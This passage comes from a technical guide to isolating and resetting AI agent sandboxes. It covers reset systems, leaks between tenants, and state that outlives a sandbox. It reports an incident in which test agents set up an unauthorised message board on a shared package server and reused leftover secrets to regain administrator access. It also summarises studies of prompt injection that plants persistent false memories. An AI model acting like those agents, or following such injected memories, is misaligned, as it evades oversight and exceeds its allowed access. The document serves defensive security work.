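The two measurements differ because a restore delays users only when another request is already waiting. The latency test left time between requests, whereas the throughput test kept the function constantly busy. Under constant load, a restore of r milliseconds after a request of w milliseconds takes up r/(r + w) of the total time. With a restore of 3.7 milliseconds, a 4-millisecond function loses 48% of its capacity, a 100-millisecond function loses 3.6% and a 900-millisecond function loses 0.4%. Alzayat and colleagues cite 900 milliseconds as the median for functions on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the largest losses apply to unusually short functions.

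Restore time also depends on the amount of memory. Among 14 functions that the researchers examined in detail, the slowest restore took 162 milliseconds, for a function that used about 850 MB of memory and changed about 220 MB of it. JavaScript functions generally did worst, losing up to 86% of their throughput. One image-resizing function took 54% longer per request, partly because each restore also returned the runtime's memory clean-up to an earlier state.

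In one case, resetting with Groundhog made a Python function faster. The function had a memory leak that slowed it down a little more with each request, and Groundhog removed the leaked memory at each reset. Leftover state can therefore harm performance even when it poses no security risk.

Alzayat and colleagues also compared Groundhog with Faasm, a research platform that runs functions in WebAssembly, a language-level sandbox. Faasm can quickly return a function's memory to its starting state, and its reset times for Python were similar to Groundhog's. But most of the Python functions ran considerably slower, because the Python interpreter is less efficient in WebAssembly. An operator should therefore compare the total time each system takes to run a function and reset it.

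Groundhog restores only memory. The prototype doesn't support functions that start other processes, and it relies on functions not opening files or network connections directly. A coding agent does most of these things in its first few shell commands. In an earlier version of the paper, Alzayat, Mace and colleagues (2022) note that each restore also erases any cache in the function's memory, so developers must store caches elsewhere. Groundhog's manager can skip the restore between requests from people who trust each other, which saves time but leaves any hostile code in place.

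### REWIND

Song and colleagues' REWIND system also removes leftover processes and files. It adds two operations to the Linux kernel, one that saves a container's clean state and one that restores it. A trusted process in the container calls the restore operation after every request.

For memory, the kernel keeps a record of each saved page next to the record of the current one. As with fork, the two share a physical page until the function writes to it. During a reset, the kernel leaves unchanged pages alone and copies the original contents back over the changed ones. It keeps the function's copy of each changed page because the next request will probably write to the same page and can then do so without an interruption. Pages that were blank in the clean state need no saved copy, since the kernel can fill them with zeros.

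The kernel then ends every process and thread that didn't exist in the clean state. It also closes any files and network connections that the function opened during the request.

For files, REWIND uses a writable layer over a read-only base, as DeltaBox does. It saves the contents of that layer along with the clean state. After a request, it goes through the files in the layer, replaces changed files with the originals and deletes files that have no original.

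Song and colleagues compared REWIND with Groundhog, forking and ordinary reuse. REWIND's restores took 10.7% as long as Groundhog's, and its containers used 11% more memory on average than ordinary reused ones. Groundhog used the most memory because it saves a full copy of the process. Two mathematical functions ran 19% and 11% faster with REWIND than with ordinary reuse because REWIND keeps blank memory ready for the next request.

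The difference in memory use matters on a crowded machine. The researchers replayed 20 minutes of requests based on Azure traffic, using functions that don't write files. With 8 GB of memory, every method handled about 17 requests a second. With 4 GB, forking and Groundhog fell behind because the platform had to remove containers and start them again, while REWIND stayed close to ordinary reuse. With 2 GB or less, all the methods slowed down.

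Song and colleagues criticise Groundhog for its memory use and slower restores, and for leaving processes and files behind. Groundhog also failed to run their four test functions that work with files. Their most serious security objection is that Groundhog needs administrator privileges inside the container, which an attacker could use against the whole machine. Groundhog reduces this risk by removing privileges from the function's process before it starts, so an attacker would first have to take over Groundhog's manager.

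REWIND avoids this by doing the work in the kernel. However, it changes 977 lines of Linux, and an operator would have to maintain that modified kernel through every security update, whereas Groundhog runs on standard Linux. A mistake in REWIND's kernel code could also affect every container on the machine.

The evidence for REWIND's security is limited. The test used one vulnerable function and one hostile input, which started a background process that kept writing to a temporary file. The reset removed both the process and the file. This shows that REWIND removes obvious residue, but not that it would remove code designed to survive a reset.

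REWIND decides whether an existing file has changed by comparing modification times. Programs can often set those times themselves, so hostile code might change a file without REWIND detecting it. The researchers don't assume that the function itself is malicious, but the operator of an agent sandbox should. Throwing away the whole writable layer would be safer, but the file system REWIND uses doesn't allow this while the container is running. The operator would have to restart the container and lose much of the time the reset was supposed to save.

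The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Memory | Processes | Files | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork for each request | Discards the copy's memory | Can leave background programs running | Leaves them | The program has one thread |
| Groundhog | Restores changed pages | Prototype doesn't support extra processes | Leaves them | The manager can read and write the function's memory |
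| REWIND | Restores changed pages | Ends those that are new | Restores changed files, deletes new ones | The operator maintains a modified kernel |
| New sandbox from a clean template | Starts clean | Starts clean | Starts clean | The operator can afford the start-up time and capacity |

### Short calculations are the best case

Groundhog and REWIND both assume that a request needs nothing from the one before it and that the container handles one request at a time. A tool that runs short Python calculations meets both conditions if every call contains all the data it needs. Short calls also benefit most from a fast reset. For a 50-millisecond calculation, a 3.7-millisecond reset would take up 7% of the total time, while a 425-millisecond virtual machine restore would take up 89%.

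Resetting a sandbox saves a lot only if the next call can come from any customer. In the earlier example of 10,000 customers who each send a few calculations a day, a sandbox reserved for one customer would rarely receive a second call soon enough to be worth keeping. But when customers share a sandbox, the separation between them depends entirely on the reset, and missing even one place where data or code can hide exposes one customer after another.

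An operator should decide whether tenants can share a sandbox based on who wrote the code it runs. If a tool runs only the operator's own code, such as a fixed program that converts spreadsheets, the main danger is a bug that leaks one tenant's data to the next, which Groundhog and REWIND address directly. Some operators could reasonably share such a tool between tenants and reset it after each call, though a flaw in the program could still let an attacker in. Code that a model writes during the task is riskier, because a hidden instruction may have shaped it and it can attack the reset itself. An operator should run that code in a sandbox that never serves another tenant, even if a reset is available.

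AWS similarly directs customers who run untrusted or AI-generated code to MicroVMs, with a separate sandbox for each session, rather than to the functions that reuse environments between requests.

### Why long runs fit poorly

A reset after each tool call would erase the files, packages and services that a coding agent needs for the next one. The operator could exempt them, but hostile code can survive in anything the reset skips. In practice, the reset has to wait until the run ends, so an intruder can stay active until then.

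Restoring memory after a run achieves little for an agent that works through a shell, because the agent does nearly everything in separate programs and most of these have finished by the end of the run. Once the operator has ended the others and replaced the files, only an empty container and its kernel remain from the old sandbox. Reusing the container saves perhaps a few seconds after a run that may have lasted an hour. Resetting memory is more useful for a long-lived interpreter that takes a long time to load its libraries.

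The reset would also take longer than the published figures suggest, because REWIND checks files one at a time. In its most file-heavy test, the function created 11 files totaling 9 MB. A coding agent that installs a project's dependencies can easily create tens of thousands of files.

Both systems also need a moment when no request is in progress. Agents often run several tool calls at once or leave a development server running on purpose, so restoring the sandbox after one call can destroy the work of another. Serverless computing is also moving away from handling one request at a time. AWS's newer Web Functions handle several requests at once in the same environment, so a busy environment may never be idle long enough to reset.

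The most important assumption is that the kernel is sound. Groundhog uses the kernel to find which pages have changed, and REWIND relies on it for most of the cleaning. Hostile code that controls the kernel can exempt itself from the reset and still make the reset appear to have succeeded. This is more of a concern with agents, because operators often give them administrator rights inside the sandbox to install software. In a container, those rights make it easier to attack the kernel that all the containers share. In a microVM, they may give the agent control of the microVM's own kernel from the start.

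A microVM offers the better option of restoring the whole virtual machine from outside. The host's software discards the machine's memory and disk, including its kernel, and loads a clean template. Hostile code inside the machine can't prevent this unless it has already escaped to the host. But this amounts to replacing the sandbox, so it takes as long as starting a new one from a template, not the few milliseconds that Groundhog or REWIND takes.

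DeltaBox restores agent sandboxes quickly, but it doesn't reset some shared files, so an operator shouldn't rely on it to remove an intruder.

Restoring memory can also make random numbers repeat between successive runs in one sandbox, much as they do with templates. Alzayat and colleagues say functions should get random numbers from the platform instead of a generator in their own memory. An agent's programs won't all follow that rule, so the operator has to supply fresh random data after every reset.

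### Carrying out a reset

A reset can still be worthwhile for one tenant's repeated short calls, or for a tool that takes minutes to load. The controller should direct it from outside the sandbox, in this order:

1. Stop sending work to the sandbox, copy out the results and cancel the run's credentials.
2. End every process that wasn't part of the clean state. This has to happen before the files are replaced, because a surviving process could change them again.
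3. Discard the writable files and attach a clean set. Avoid searching the old files for suspicious changes, since a search can miss some.
4. Restore or restart the process that will serve the next run, with new network connections and fresh random data.
5. Destroy the sandbox if any step fails or takes longer than expected.

The last rule matters because a failed reset may be the only visible sign of an intruder, and an operator who retries until the reset succeeds would lose that sign.

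A sandbox that is reset still needs a maximum age and number of runs, in case the reset keeps missing something an earlier run left behind. Replacing the sandbox also brings in security updates, while a reset only returns it to the state it had when it was created.

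## Keeping agents that run at the same time apart

A reset cleans a sandbox between runs, but it can't protect two agents running at the same time from each other. If they share a process, a machine or a package server, a compromised agent can read or change the other's work while it is in progress.

### What agents can share

| The agents share | What a compromised agent could reach | What removes the sharing |
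|---|---|---|
| One process | Everything in its memory, including other agents' data, keys and open connections | A separate process for each agent |
| One container | Other agents' files, stored credentials, running programs and local network ports | A separate container for each agent |
| One kernel | Every container on the machine, if the agent can exploit a kernel bug | A separate microVM for each agent |
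| One physical host | Every virtual machine on the host, if the agent can exploit a bug in the software that runs them | A host reserved for one tenant |
| One network service | Whatever the service lets its users read or change | A separate copy of the service for each tenant |

Agents can be separated at one level and still share resources at a broader one. For example, two agents in separate processes can't simply read each other's variables, but if both processes run in one container under the same user account, either agent can edit the other's files and stop its programs.

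Language-level isolates only partly separate code running in the same process. TanStack's *Code Mode Isolate Drivers* describes a JavaScript tool that runs model-written code in a new isolate each time. When that code calls one of the application's own functions, the call goes back to the host process, which all the isolates share. If the function keeps one customer's data in a global variable, another customer's code may still get it, even though both isolates were new.

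Agents on one physical host also compete for its processor, memory and disk. An agent that fills the disk can stop its neighbours' work without breaking out of its sandbox, so every sandbox needs resource limits. An agent that shares a processor with a neighbour can use precise timing measurements to learn something about what the neighbour is doing. A reserved host removes this risk but is expensive. For most coding work, resource limits and a microVM are probably enough.

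Two agents in microVMs on separate hosts can still share a network service, such as a package server, and no improvement to either sandbox removes that connection.

### One container for a whole job

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system in which several agents look for security holes in a web application. A coordinator agent plans the work and hands tasks to sandbox agents, which run shell commands and Python. A validation agent then tries each proposed attack to check that it works. Each sandbox agent has its own conversation with the model, but all the agents in a job use the same Docker container.

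MAPTA creates a new container for each job and adds only the credentials the job needs. When the job ends, MAPTA removes the container, deletes the job's secrets and keeps only the evidence and minimal logs. A compromise therefore ends with the job unless it has spread outside the container or into something the system keeps.

Because its agents share a container, MAPTA sets it up only once. If installing the tools took three minutes, six agents in separate containers would need 18 minutes of setup in total, although the setups could run in parallel and a template could avoid most of the work. Sharing also helps the agents cooperate. One agent can log in to the target application and leave the login cookie for the others, or compile a program that they all use. MAPTA's main benchmark result, a 76.9% success rate on 104 challenges, does not measure this benefit because a single agent worked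 on each challenge.

Sharing a sandbox carries a particular danger here because the agents read material from applications that may be hostile. If one sandbox agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, it could copy the job's credentials, replace the network scanner with a version that misses open ports, or change another agent's results. Separate conversations delay the spread of the instructions, but another agent will take them in when it reads a file that contains them. A background process that the compromised agent started can also keep running until the whole job ends, even if that agent's own task took only a minute.

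The coordinator is the most valuable target because it can also read email accounts and send alerts through Slack, a workplace messaging service. If it relies on a false result from the container, it may send a false alert or follow the attacker's instructions using tools the sandbox agents don't have.

The validation agent is meant to catch false findings but works in the same container as the agents it checks. A compromised agent could alter the Python interpreter so that a failed attack appears to succeed or a real security hole appears harmless. An operator could prevent this by running validation in a new container. The validation agent needs only the proposed attack, usually a script or a series of web requests, and perhaps a fresh login. The other agents could keep sharing a container, which seems reasonable when they work for the same tenant with the same credentials.

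### Workers that mix up their clients

A worker process that serves several users at once can leak data without any hostile code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents use outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. An operator may run one server process for all its users. In February 2026, a security advisory warned that the official TypeScript library for building these servers could send one client's data to another.

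Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536*, which reproduces the advisory, explains how a server can send one client's answer to another. Client programs number their requests from zero, so different clients often use the same numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob both send a request numbered 3 at about the same time, and the server handles both through one shared connection object. The object keeps a table that matches each request number to a connection, and Bob's entry overwrites Alice's. When Alice's answer is ready, the object looks up number 3 and sends the answer to Bob.

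A related fault affected applications that gave each client its own connection object but attached all of these objects to the same server object. The server object stored only the most recent connection, so progress messages and questions meant for an earlier client could go to a later one.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), the faults affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and had a severity of 7.1 out of 10. Version 1.26.0 stops with an error when an application tries to reuse the objects, so developers have to create new ones for each request or session. Applications that already did this were never affected. The fix in effect limits how long these objects live, but it doesn't separate anything else in the process.

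Operators can also run the faulty version without choosing it. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) reports that versions of the mcp-handler package before 1.1.0 accepted the old library. One client of an affected server could receive another client's login details as well as its tool results.

In 2025, an MCP server run by Asana, a project-management software company, leaked data between customers. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana found the bug on 4 June and that there had been no external attack. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and that other organisations might have seen data including tasks, comments and uploaded files. According to SANS's *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), Asana kept the service disabled from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection to it. The cause may have differed from the faults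 in the TypeScript library, but the incident shows how many customers one shared server can affect.

The workflow-automation platform n8n had a flaw that let data leak from its task runner, the process that executes JavaScript users include in their workflows. JavaScript normally fills a new block of memory with zeros, but some faster functions skip that step, so the block may still contain whatever the process last stored there. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61917* (2026) explains that users could call these functions in the task runner and read data left by other requests and tasks, including secrets and access tokens.

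The developers fixed this in version 1.114.3, but in March 2026 NVD's *CVE-2026-27496 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reported that users could still obtain uncleared memory in later versions. The new fixes were in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1. An operator who had installed only the earlier fix was still exposed.

n8n can start a task runner as a child process (internal mode), or a separate program can start and manage it (external mode). n8n's *Set up task runners* tells operators to use external mode in production, because in internal mode anyone who can edit a workflow may be able to read n8n's database and stored credentials. The developers plan to remove internal mode.

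External mode does more to protect n8n from its users than to protect users from each other. According to NVD, external mode limits the memory leak to data inside the runner process, which can still include data from other users' tasks. Another flaw let hostile code break out of the runner's restrictions, and GitLab warns that even in external mode the code might then reach other tasks on the same runner. Operators whose users don't trust each other should give each tenant a separate runner. Updating the software fixes the known flaws, and separate runners limit the damage from any found later.

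### How the boundary and the lifetime work together

An intruder who stays longer has more time to break through the boundary around the sandbox. For illustration, suppose the intruder arrives when the sandbox starts and has a 1% chance per hour of escaping from a container, but only a 0.01% chance per hour of escaping from a microVM. The percentages in the table give the chance of an escape before the sandbox ends:

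| | Sandbox lives one hour | Sandbox lives one week |
|---|---|---|
| Weak boundary (container) | 1%. Little time to try, but success endangers every container on the host | 82%. Plenty of time to try, while new neighbours keep arriving |
| Strong boundary (microVM) | 0.01%. The intruder can usually reach only one short run | 1.7%. The intruder can read a week of one tenant's work but seldom reaches other tenants |

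An escape is about as likely from the short-lived container as from the long-lived microVM. An intruder in the microVM can read everything its tenant does for a week, while an intruder in the container can read only an hour of activity but faces a weaker boundary to other tenants. A service with many tenants should usually get the stronger boundary first, while a team that works alone may gain more from a shorter sandbox lifetime.

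The calculation may make the short-lived container look better than it is. An attacker who already has a working kernel exploit can use it within seconds, so an hour is enough. If every new sandbox installs the same malicious package, the attacker gets 168 one-hour attempts in a week, which brings the chance of an escape back to 82%.

Once an intruder controls the host's kernel, replacing a container does not remove the intruder. The new container may start with clean files, but the compromised kernel can read its memory and change the programs it runs. The operator has to replace the host as well, so hosts need a maximum age even when every sandbox on them is short-lived.

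The formula for reused sandboxes can also give a rough estimate of the benefit of replacing hosts often, if it is applied to the host instead of the sandbox. Suppose a host runs 50 one-hour sandboxes at a time and one run in a million takes over the host's kernel undetected. A host that lives for 30 days serves 36,000 runs, and the intruder affects about 1.8% of them on average. If the operator replaces the host every day, each host serves 1,200 runs and the share falls to about 0.06%.

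These rates are guesses. The earlier examples assumed that one run in a thousand compromises its own sandbox, which affects 0.1% of runs when each has a new sandbox. A kernel takeover that is a thousand times rarer affects 18 times as many runs on a host that lives for 30 days. Under these assumptions, an operator who replaces containers every hour but hosts only once a month limits the more common compromise but not the more damaging one.

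Replacing hosts uses some of their capacity. If every run lasts an hour, a host must stop accepting new runs an hour before it is replaced, and on average half of its capacity in that hour goes unused. Starting the replacement and filling its caches might take another ten minutes. Together these use about 3% of a host's capacity if it is replaced daily, or 0.4% if it is replaced weekly.

### A service that outlasted its users' sandboxes

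In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

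OpenAI had given each run its own container, but the agents all installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted. METR explains that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity and that the permissions needed to install packages also let agents post messages. An agent in a new container could therefore read what an earlier one had left. Resetting a container removed the recent part of an agent's own record but not the messages it had posted to Artifactory.

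METR's count covers messages up to 13 July, but the channel existed for much longer. OpenAI gives these dates in its own report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on the package server |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server offline, 54 days later |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board on the rebuilt server |
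| 20 July | OpenAI disables 311 repositories used for messages, 12 days later |

Agents were therefore using the rebuilt server to communicate again in less than three days. OpenAI had stopped giving new workloads the shared login and had restricted what agents could ask the server to do, but agents that were supposed to be separate still used the same server. The model behind most of the activity had also been trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. The model kept this tendency in each new container, even though the old files were gone.

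The earlier activity had left secrets on the server as well as messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model found these secrets and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI notes that this meant no hostile program had to keep running. An operator could have searched every sandbox for suspicious processes and found none, while the server still held the secrets the next agent needed.

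OpenAI reinstalled the hosts it knew were compromised, began rebuilding the whole cluster and required a microVM for every workload in that environment. It also had to remove Artifactory from the environment, because a workload with access to the same server can post to a message board as easily from a microVM as from a container.

OpenAI reported the dates for its own systems, and METR didn't check them. METR's figures cover only the main board, so they leave out a small amount of communication elsewhere. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. These limits cast little doubt on the finding that the board outlasted individual containers by weeks.

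Destroying sandboxes doesn't erase what their agents left on a service they all use. The simplest solution is to install the packages in the template, so that agents don't need a package server during a run. If they need one, the operator can fill it beforehand from an approved list and give the sandboxes read-only access. A server that fetches missing packages on request is riskier, because each fetch changes what it stores and other agents may be able to see the change. In the OpenAI test, agents first noticed each other partly through the records of what others had fetched.

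If agents must be able to write to a service, each tenant should have a separate copy of it with its own storage. Each test or training attempt that has to be independent needs its own copy. Every copy also needs a maximum age, at which the operator has to destroy both the program and its storage, because restarting the program alone would leave old messages and secrets in place.

### What separation costs

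Moving work into a separate process can make a system faster. n8n's *Task Runners for Code node* reports that performance rose from about six workflow executions a second to about 35 when users' JavaScript was moved out of the main process, because the code could no longer block the rest of n8n while it ran. This is the developers' own best result, and it comes from separating users' code from n8n. Giving every user a separate runner would be a further step and would use more memory.

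Separate sandboxes also make agents repeat work that a shared cache would save. If one agent has already downloaded and compiled a project's libraries, another agent in the same container can use them immediately, while an agent elsewhere has to do it again. A read-only cache that the operator prepares in advance avoids most of this repetition. But it can't include what the agents build during the job, so agents that depend on each other's results repeat more work than agents with unrelated tasks.

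Memory often limits how many agents fit on a host. Suppose a job has five agents, its tools and services take up 1 GB, and each agent needs another 150 MB, about what one coding sandbox held between actions in the TenonAgent measurements. On a host with 64 GB available:

| Arrangement | Memory per job | Jobs per host |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents in one container | 1.75 GB | 36 |
| Validation agent in its own container, the others together | 2.75 GB | 23 |
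| A container for each agent | 5.75 GB | 11 |

The 1 GB is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the tools took up only 100 MB, five separate containers would need 1.25 GB instead of 0.85 GB, and the difference would be easier to accept. An operator should therefore measure the tools' memory use before deciding that separate containers use too much memory.

Copying processes, as DeltaBox does, can save much of the memory that agents on the same job would otherwise duplicate. Agents working for different tenants need separate microVMs, each with its own kernel and usually its own copy of the tools in memory.

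## Files, memory, credentials and checkpoints that outlive the sandbox

The package server in OpenAI's test passed messages to agents whose containers didn't exist when the messages were written. Ordinary agent systems have similar channels, because a new sandbox usually loads a workspace, instructions, memories and credentials. If a compromised sandbox wrote any of these, the new one can be compromised as soon as it starts.

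| What outlives the sandbox | How the compromise returns | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The next run executes an altered script or test | Review changes before reuse |
| Configuration and instruction files | The agent follows them, or its program runs their commands, at startup | Mount them read-only |
| Agent memory | A false entry reappears when a later task resembles it | Check entries before storage and give them deletion dates |
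| Package cache | A later installation uses an altered package | Refill the cache from a trusted source |
| Image saved from a used sandbox | Every copy starts with what the old sandbox contained | Rebuild the image from a written recipe |
| Credentials | A thief uses a stolen key from another machine | Keep validity short |
| Checkpoint | The intruder's process resumes | Count its age from the last clean start |

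### Workspaces and the files an agent reads at startup

A workspace is the folder that holds the project an agent is working on. If the controller saves the whole folder after a run and loads it into the next sandbox, it also carries over any test, build script or installed package that an intruder has altered.

Before doing any work, many coding agents read AGENTS.md, a file that describes a project's structure, commands and rules. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent adds the file to its prompt when a session starts and keeps it there throughout. One planted line can therefore influence every tool call. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent that loads several such files on every turn and can edit its own configuration, so a single compromised turn can change the instructions for all later ones.

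Settings files can be more dangerous, because they may contain commands that the agent's program runs without any input from the model. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* analyses a worm that stole credentials and then added a command to a project's Claude Code settings to run its code at the start of every session. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes other packages that hid commands in the same place, and warns that such a command can remain after the package is removed. Reinstalling clean packages in a new sandbox wouldn't help if the old settings file was carried over with the workspace.

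NVIDIA says the agent must be blocked from writing to configuration files, even inside the workspace. The user shouldn't be able to approve an exception, and only a person editing the file directly should be able to change it. One reason is that programs often run the commands in these files outside the sandbox, so a planted command could escape it. Another is that a malicious settings file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

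An operator can enforce this by keeping a trusted copy of the configuration outside the workspace and mounting it read-only in each sandbox. Hostile code with administrator rights might still cover the mounted file with another one, but as long as the controller never copies configuration files back out, the next sandbox gets the trusted version. Some agents can write the first version of AGENTS.md themselves, which this rule makes less convenient. The user can let an agent draft the file in a separate sandbox, read the draft and save it by hand.

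The rest of the workspace has to stay writable, since the agent's job is to change code. The controller should carry over as little of it as possible. It can keep only changes to the source code and discard installed packages and build results, which the next sandbox can recreate. A reviewer, or a checking program outside the sandbox, then compares these changes with the last approved version. The most urgent changes to check are those in files that other programs execute automatically, such as build scripts, test settings and lists of dependencies.

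Workspaces also need deletion dates. NVIDIA warns about old code and secrets accumulating in a long-lived sandbox, and the same warning applies to a folder reused across a hundred short-lived ones. An operator might delete a workspace 30 days after its project ends, keeping only the approved source code.

### One infected workspace, with and without review

Suppose the coding team from the earlier example gives each of its 100 weekly runs a new sandbox. During run 5, the agent installs a malicious package that plants a startup command in the workspace's settings file. The team can carry the workspace forward as it is or review it first:

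| Arrangement | Runs affected |
|---|---|
| One sandbox for all 100 runs | 96 |
| A new sandbox for each run, with the whole workspace carried over | 96 |
| A new sandbox for each run, with changes reviewed first | 1 |

Without a review, the command runs as soon as the agent starts run 6. It can read that run's keys and alter its code, and it can do the same in every later run up to the hundredth. The team destroys 96 compromised sandboxes, but the compromise reaches as many runs as it would have in a single sandbox. The only gain from using a new sandbox for each run is that the malware can't work between runs.

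With a review, the controller finds after run 5 that a settings file has changed, rejects the change and alerts the team. Run 5 is still affected, and its credentials may already have been stolen.

A real reviewer will miss some changes and is unlikely to catch them later, because each approved change becomes part of the version the reviewer compares later changes with. If the reviewer catches a planted change nine times in ten, the expected number of affected runs is 1 + 0.1 × 95, or 10.5.

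The exposure formula for reused sandboxes also applies to new sandboxes that inherit a workspace. At one compromise per thousand runs, if every compromise can hide in the workspace, 4.9% of runs are affected whether a team uses one sandbox 100 times or passes the workspace unreviewed through 100 new ones. A review that catches 90% of compromises lowers the share to about 0.6%. Carrying nothing over would lower it to 0.1%, but a team building software has to carry its code forward.

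### False entries in agent memory

Agent memory consists of notes that the system saves in one session and loads in later ones, such as a user's preferences, summaries of earlier work and procedures that succeeded. An attacker who plants a false note can affect later sessions without keeping a file or process in the sandbox.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents come to write a memory:

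- A text tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent follows a standing instruction to save whatever seems important.
- The system summarises a conversation that has become too long or has ended.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Typically, the system stores whatever the model decides to save without checking it. An attacker can choose the length of a document so that the system summarises the conversation while the hostile text is still in it. In tests on OpenClaw and Hermes, another agent with long-term memory, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average, and the rate of later retrieval was about 41%.

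In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied how long such an entry keeps affecting an agent. They linked simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into sequences, with one task per session. In the first session, they added hostile text to the result of one tool call, and they didn't intervene again. Each later session began with an empty conversation, plus whatever the memory system retrieved for the new task. They then checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

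They tested five memory systems on 93 sequences in which all the tasks came from the same domain. They also had an AI model rewrite the hostile text repeatedly to suit each memory system, using feedback from trial runs. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model, the results were:

| Memory system | Sequences affected later, original text | Sequences affected later, rewritten text | Later tasks affected, original text | Later tasks affected, rewritten text |
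|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% |

Most of the systems stored the text nearly every time, so the differences between them arose mainly after storage. Graphiti stored some form of it in 98% of sequences but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the complete text but returned only short facts that omitted the hostile part.

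False memories also multiplied, because an agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, creating a second entry with the same instruction. With the rewritten text, A-MEM retrieved at least one of these later entries in 63% of the sessions where it retrieved any hostile content. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave the later ones in place.

In mixed sequences of up to 60 sessions, later tasks in four of the five systems were less likely to be affected as more sessions passed after the first. Letta's rate stayed at around 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because it keeps a core of memories permanently in the model's context. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero and Memora had the highest, at 5.3% of later tasks. Even so, 45% of Memora's sequences were affected at least once.

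The researchers used simulated tasks and tested no defences. They compared complete memory systems, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one design choice. Still, starting a new conversation in every session didn't stop the attack, and a new sandbox wouldn't either if it loaded the same memory.

Telling the model not to save memories from outside documents is an unreliable defence. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tried to plant false memories in assistants based on six models. When the false memory concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour, a simple warning lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 only from 99.4% to 96.8%. An automatically refined warning reduced it to zero. On Kimi-K2.6, the original attack succeeded 6.2% of the time against the refined warning, but an attack adapted to that warning succeeded 64.6% of the time.

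The effect of a stored false memory depends on the task. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of agents that take actions, the system retrieved a planted memory for 94–98% of related requests but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. After retrieving it for a related request, agents acted on it in 60–89% of tests. A false memory about invoices could therefore remain unnoticed for months in an agent that mostly writes code. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), which tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, finds that a defensive prompt greatly reduces harmful writes but gives little protection once an instruction is in memory.

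Filters that inspect each entry before storage also have limits. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that they become much less effective when the attack is more complicated than inserting a directly false entry. Yang and colleagues describe that work as showing that some entries look harmless and become dangerous only in combination or when a later event triggers them.

A run that has read outside content should only propose memories, which the controller keeps apart until a person or a separate program checks them. A person should approve any standing instruction or reusable procedure, since these directly control later work. Each memory should record the run that wrote it and the memories that run had loaded, so that the operator can trace a memory to later ones it may have influenced. A run with powerful credentials, such as one that publishes software, can start without optional memory.

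Every memory entry should also have a deletion date, and a new entry should inherit the earliest date among the entries that contributed to it. Otherwise, if entries last 30 days, a false memory that the agent rewrites every week would never expire.

### Package caches and images saved from used sandboxes

If sandboxes can write to a shared package cache, a compromised sandbox can replace a library that the next one installs. As with a package server, a trusted job should fill the cache and agents should only read from it.

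A package manager can also compare each file with a fingerprint, a short value calculated from the file's contents, that the project recorded in advance. This works only if the intruder couldn't change the recorded fingerprint, so a reviewer should check the list of fingerprints too. It's less useful for software that an agent has compiled, because nobody has published the expected fingerprint, so a trusted job should compile that software again. Blocking installation scripts is only a partial defence, since Sonar found that the worm could use a type of script that runs even when the user has blocked another common type.

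Saved images carry a similar risk, because an image saved from a used sandbox includes whatever the agent left there. A template made before untrusted work gives every copy a clean start, but some services make it easy to use an image of a used sandbox as a template. Modal's *Snapshots* explains that a saved file system is an image and remains until the user deletes it. E2B suggests that one user or agent can set up an environment, save it and let others start from that state.

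Deleting a sandbox may not delete its saved copies. Vercel, a hosting company, saves a sandbox's files by default when the sandbox stops, and keeps these snapshots available even after the user deletes the sandbox. An operator who destroys a suspicious sandbox there has to deal with its snapshots too.

The alternative is to rebuild images from a recipe, a written list of installation steps that starts from a trusted image and involves no agent. If an agent installs a useful tool, a developer can add it to the recipe instead of saving the agent's sandbox. This can also improve performance. E2B recommends templates over snapshots where either would work because templates start faster and use less memory.

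Saved images that contain an agent's work need a deletion date, and it matters whether the rule counts from creation or from last use. Modal keeps saved directories for 30 days after their last use, so a team that loads one every day can keep it forever, just as steady traffic can keep an idle timeout from ever triggering. It deletes memory snapshots seven days after creation, which sets a maximum age for each snapshot. However, restoring one and saving it again would produce a new snapshot with another seven days.

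### Credentials that remain valid

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, provides credentials when it creates a sandbox and removes them when it deletes the sandbox. This keeps the next job from finding them, but it doesn't invalidate a copy an attacker has already sent elsewhere.

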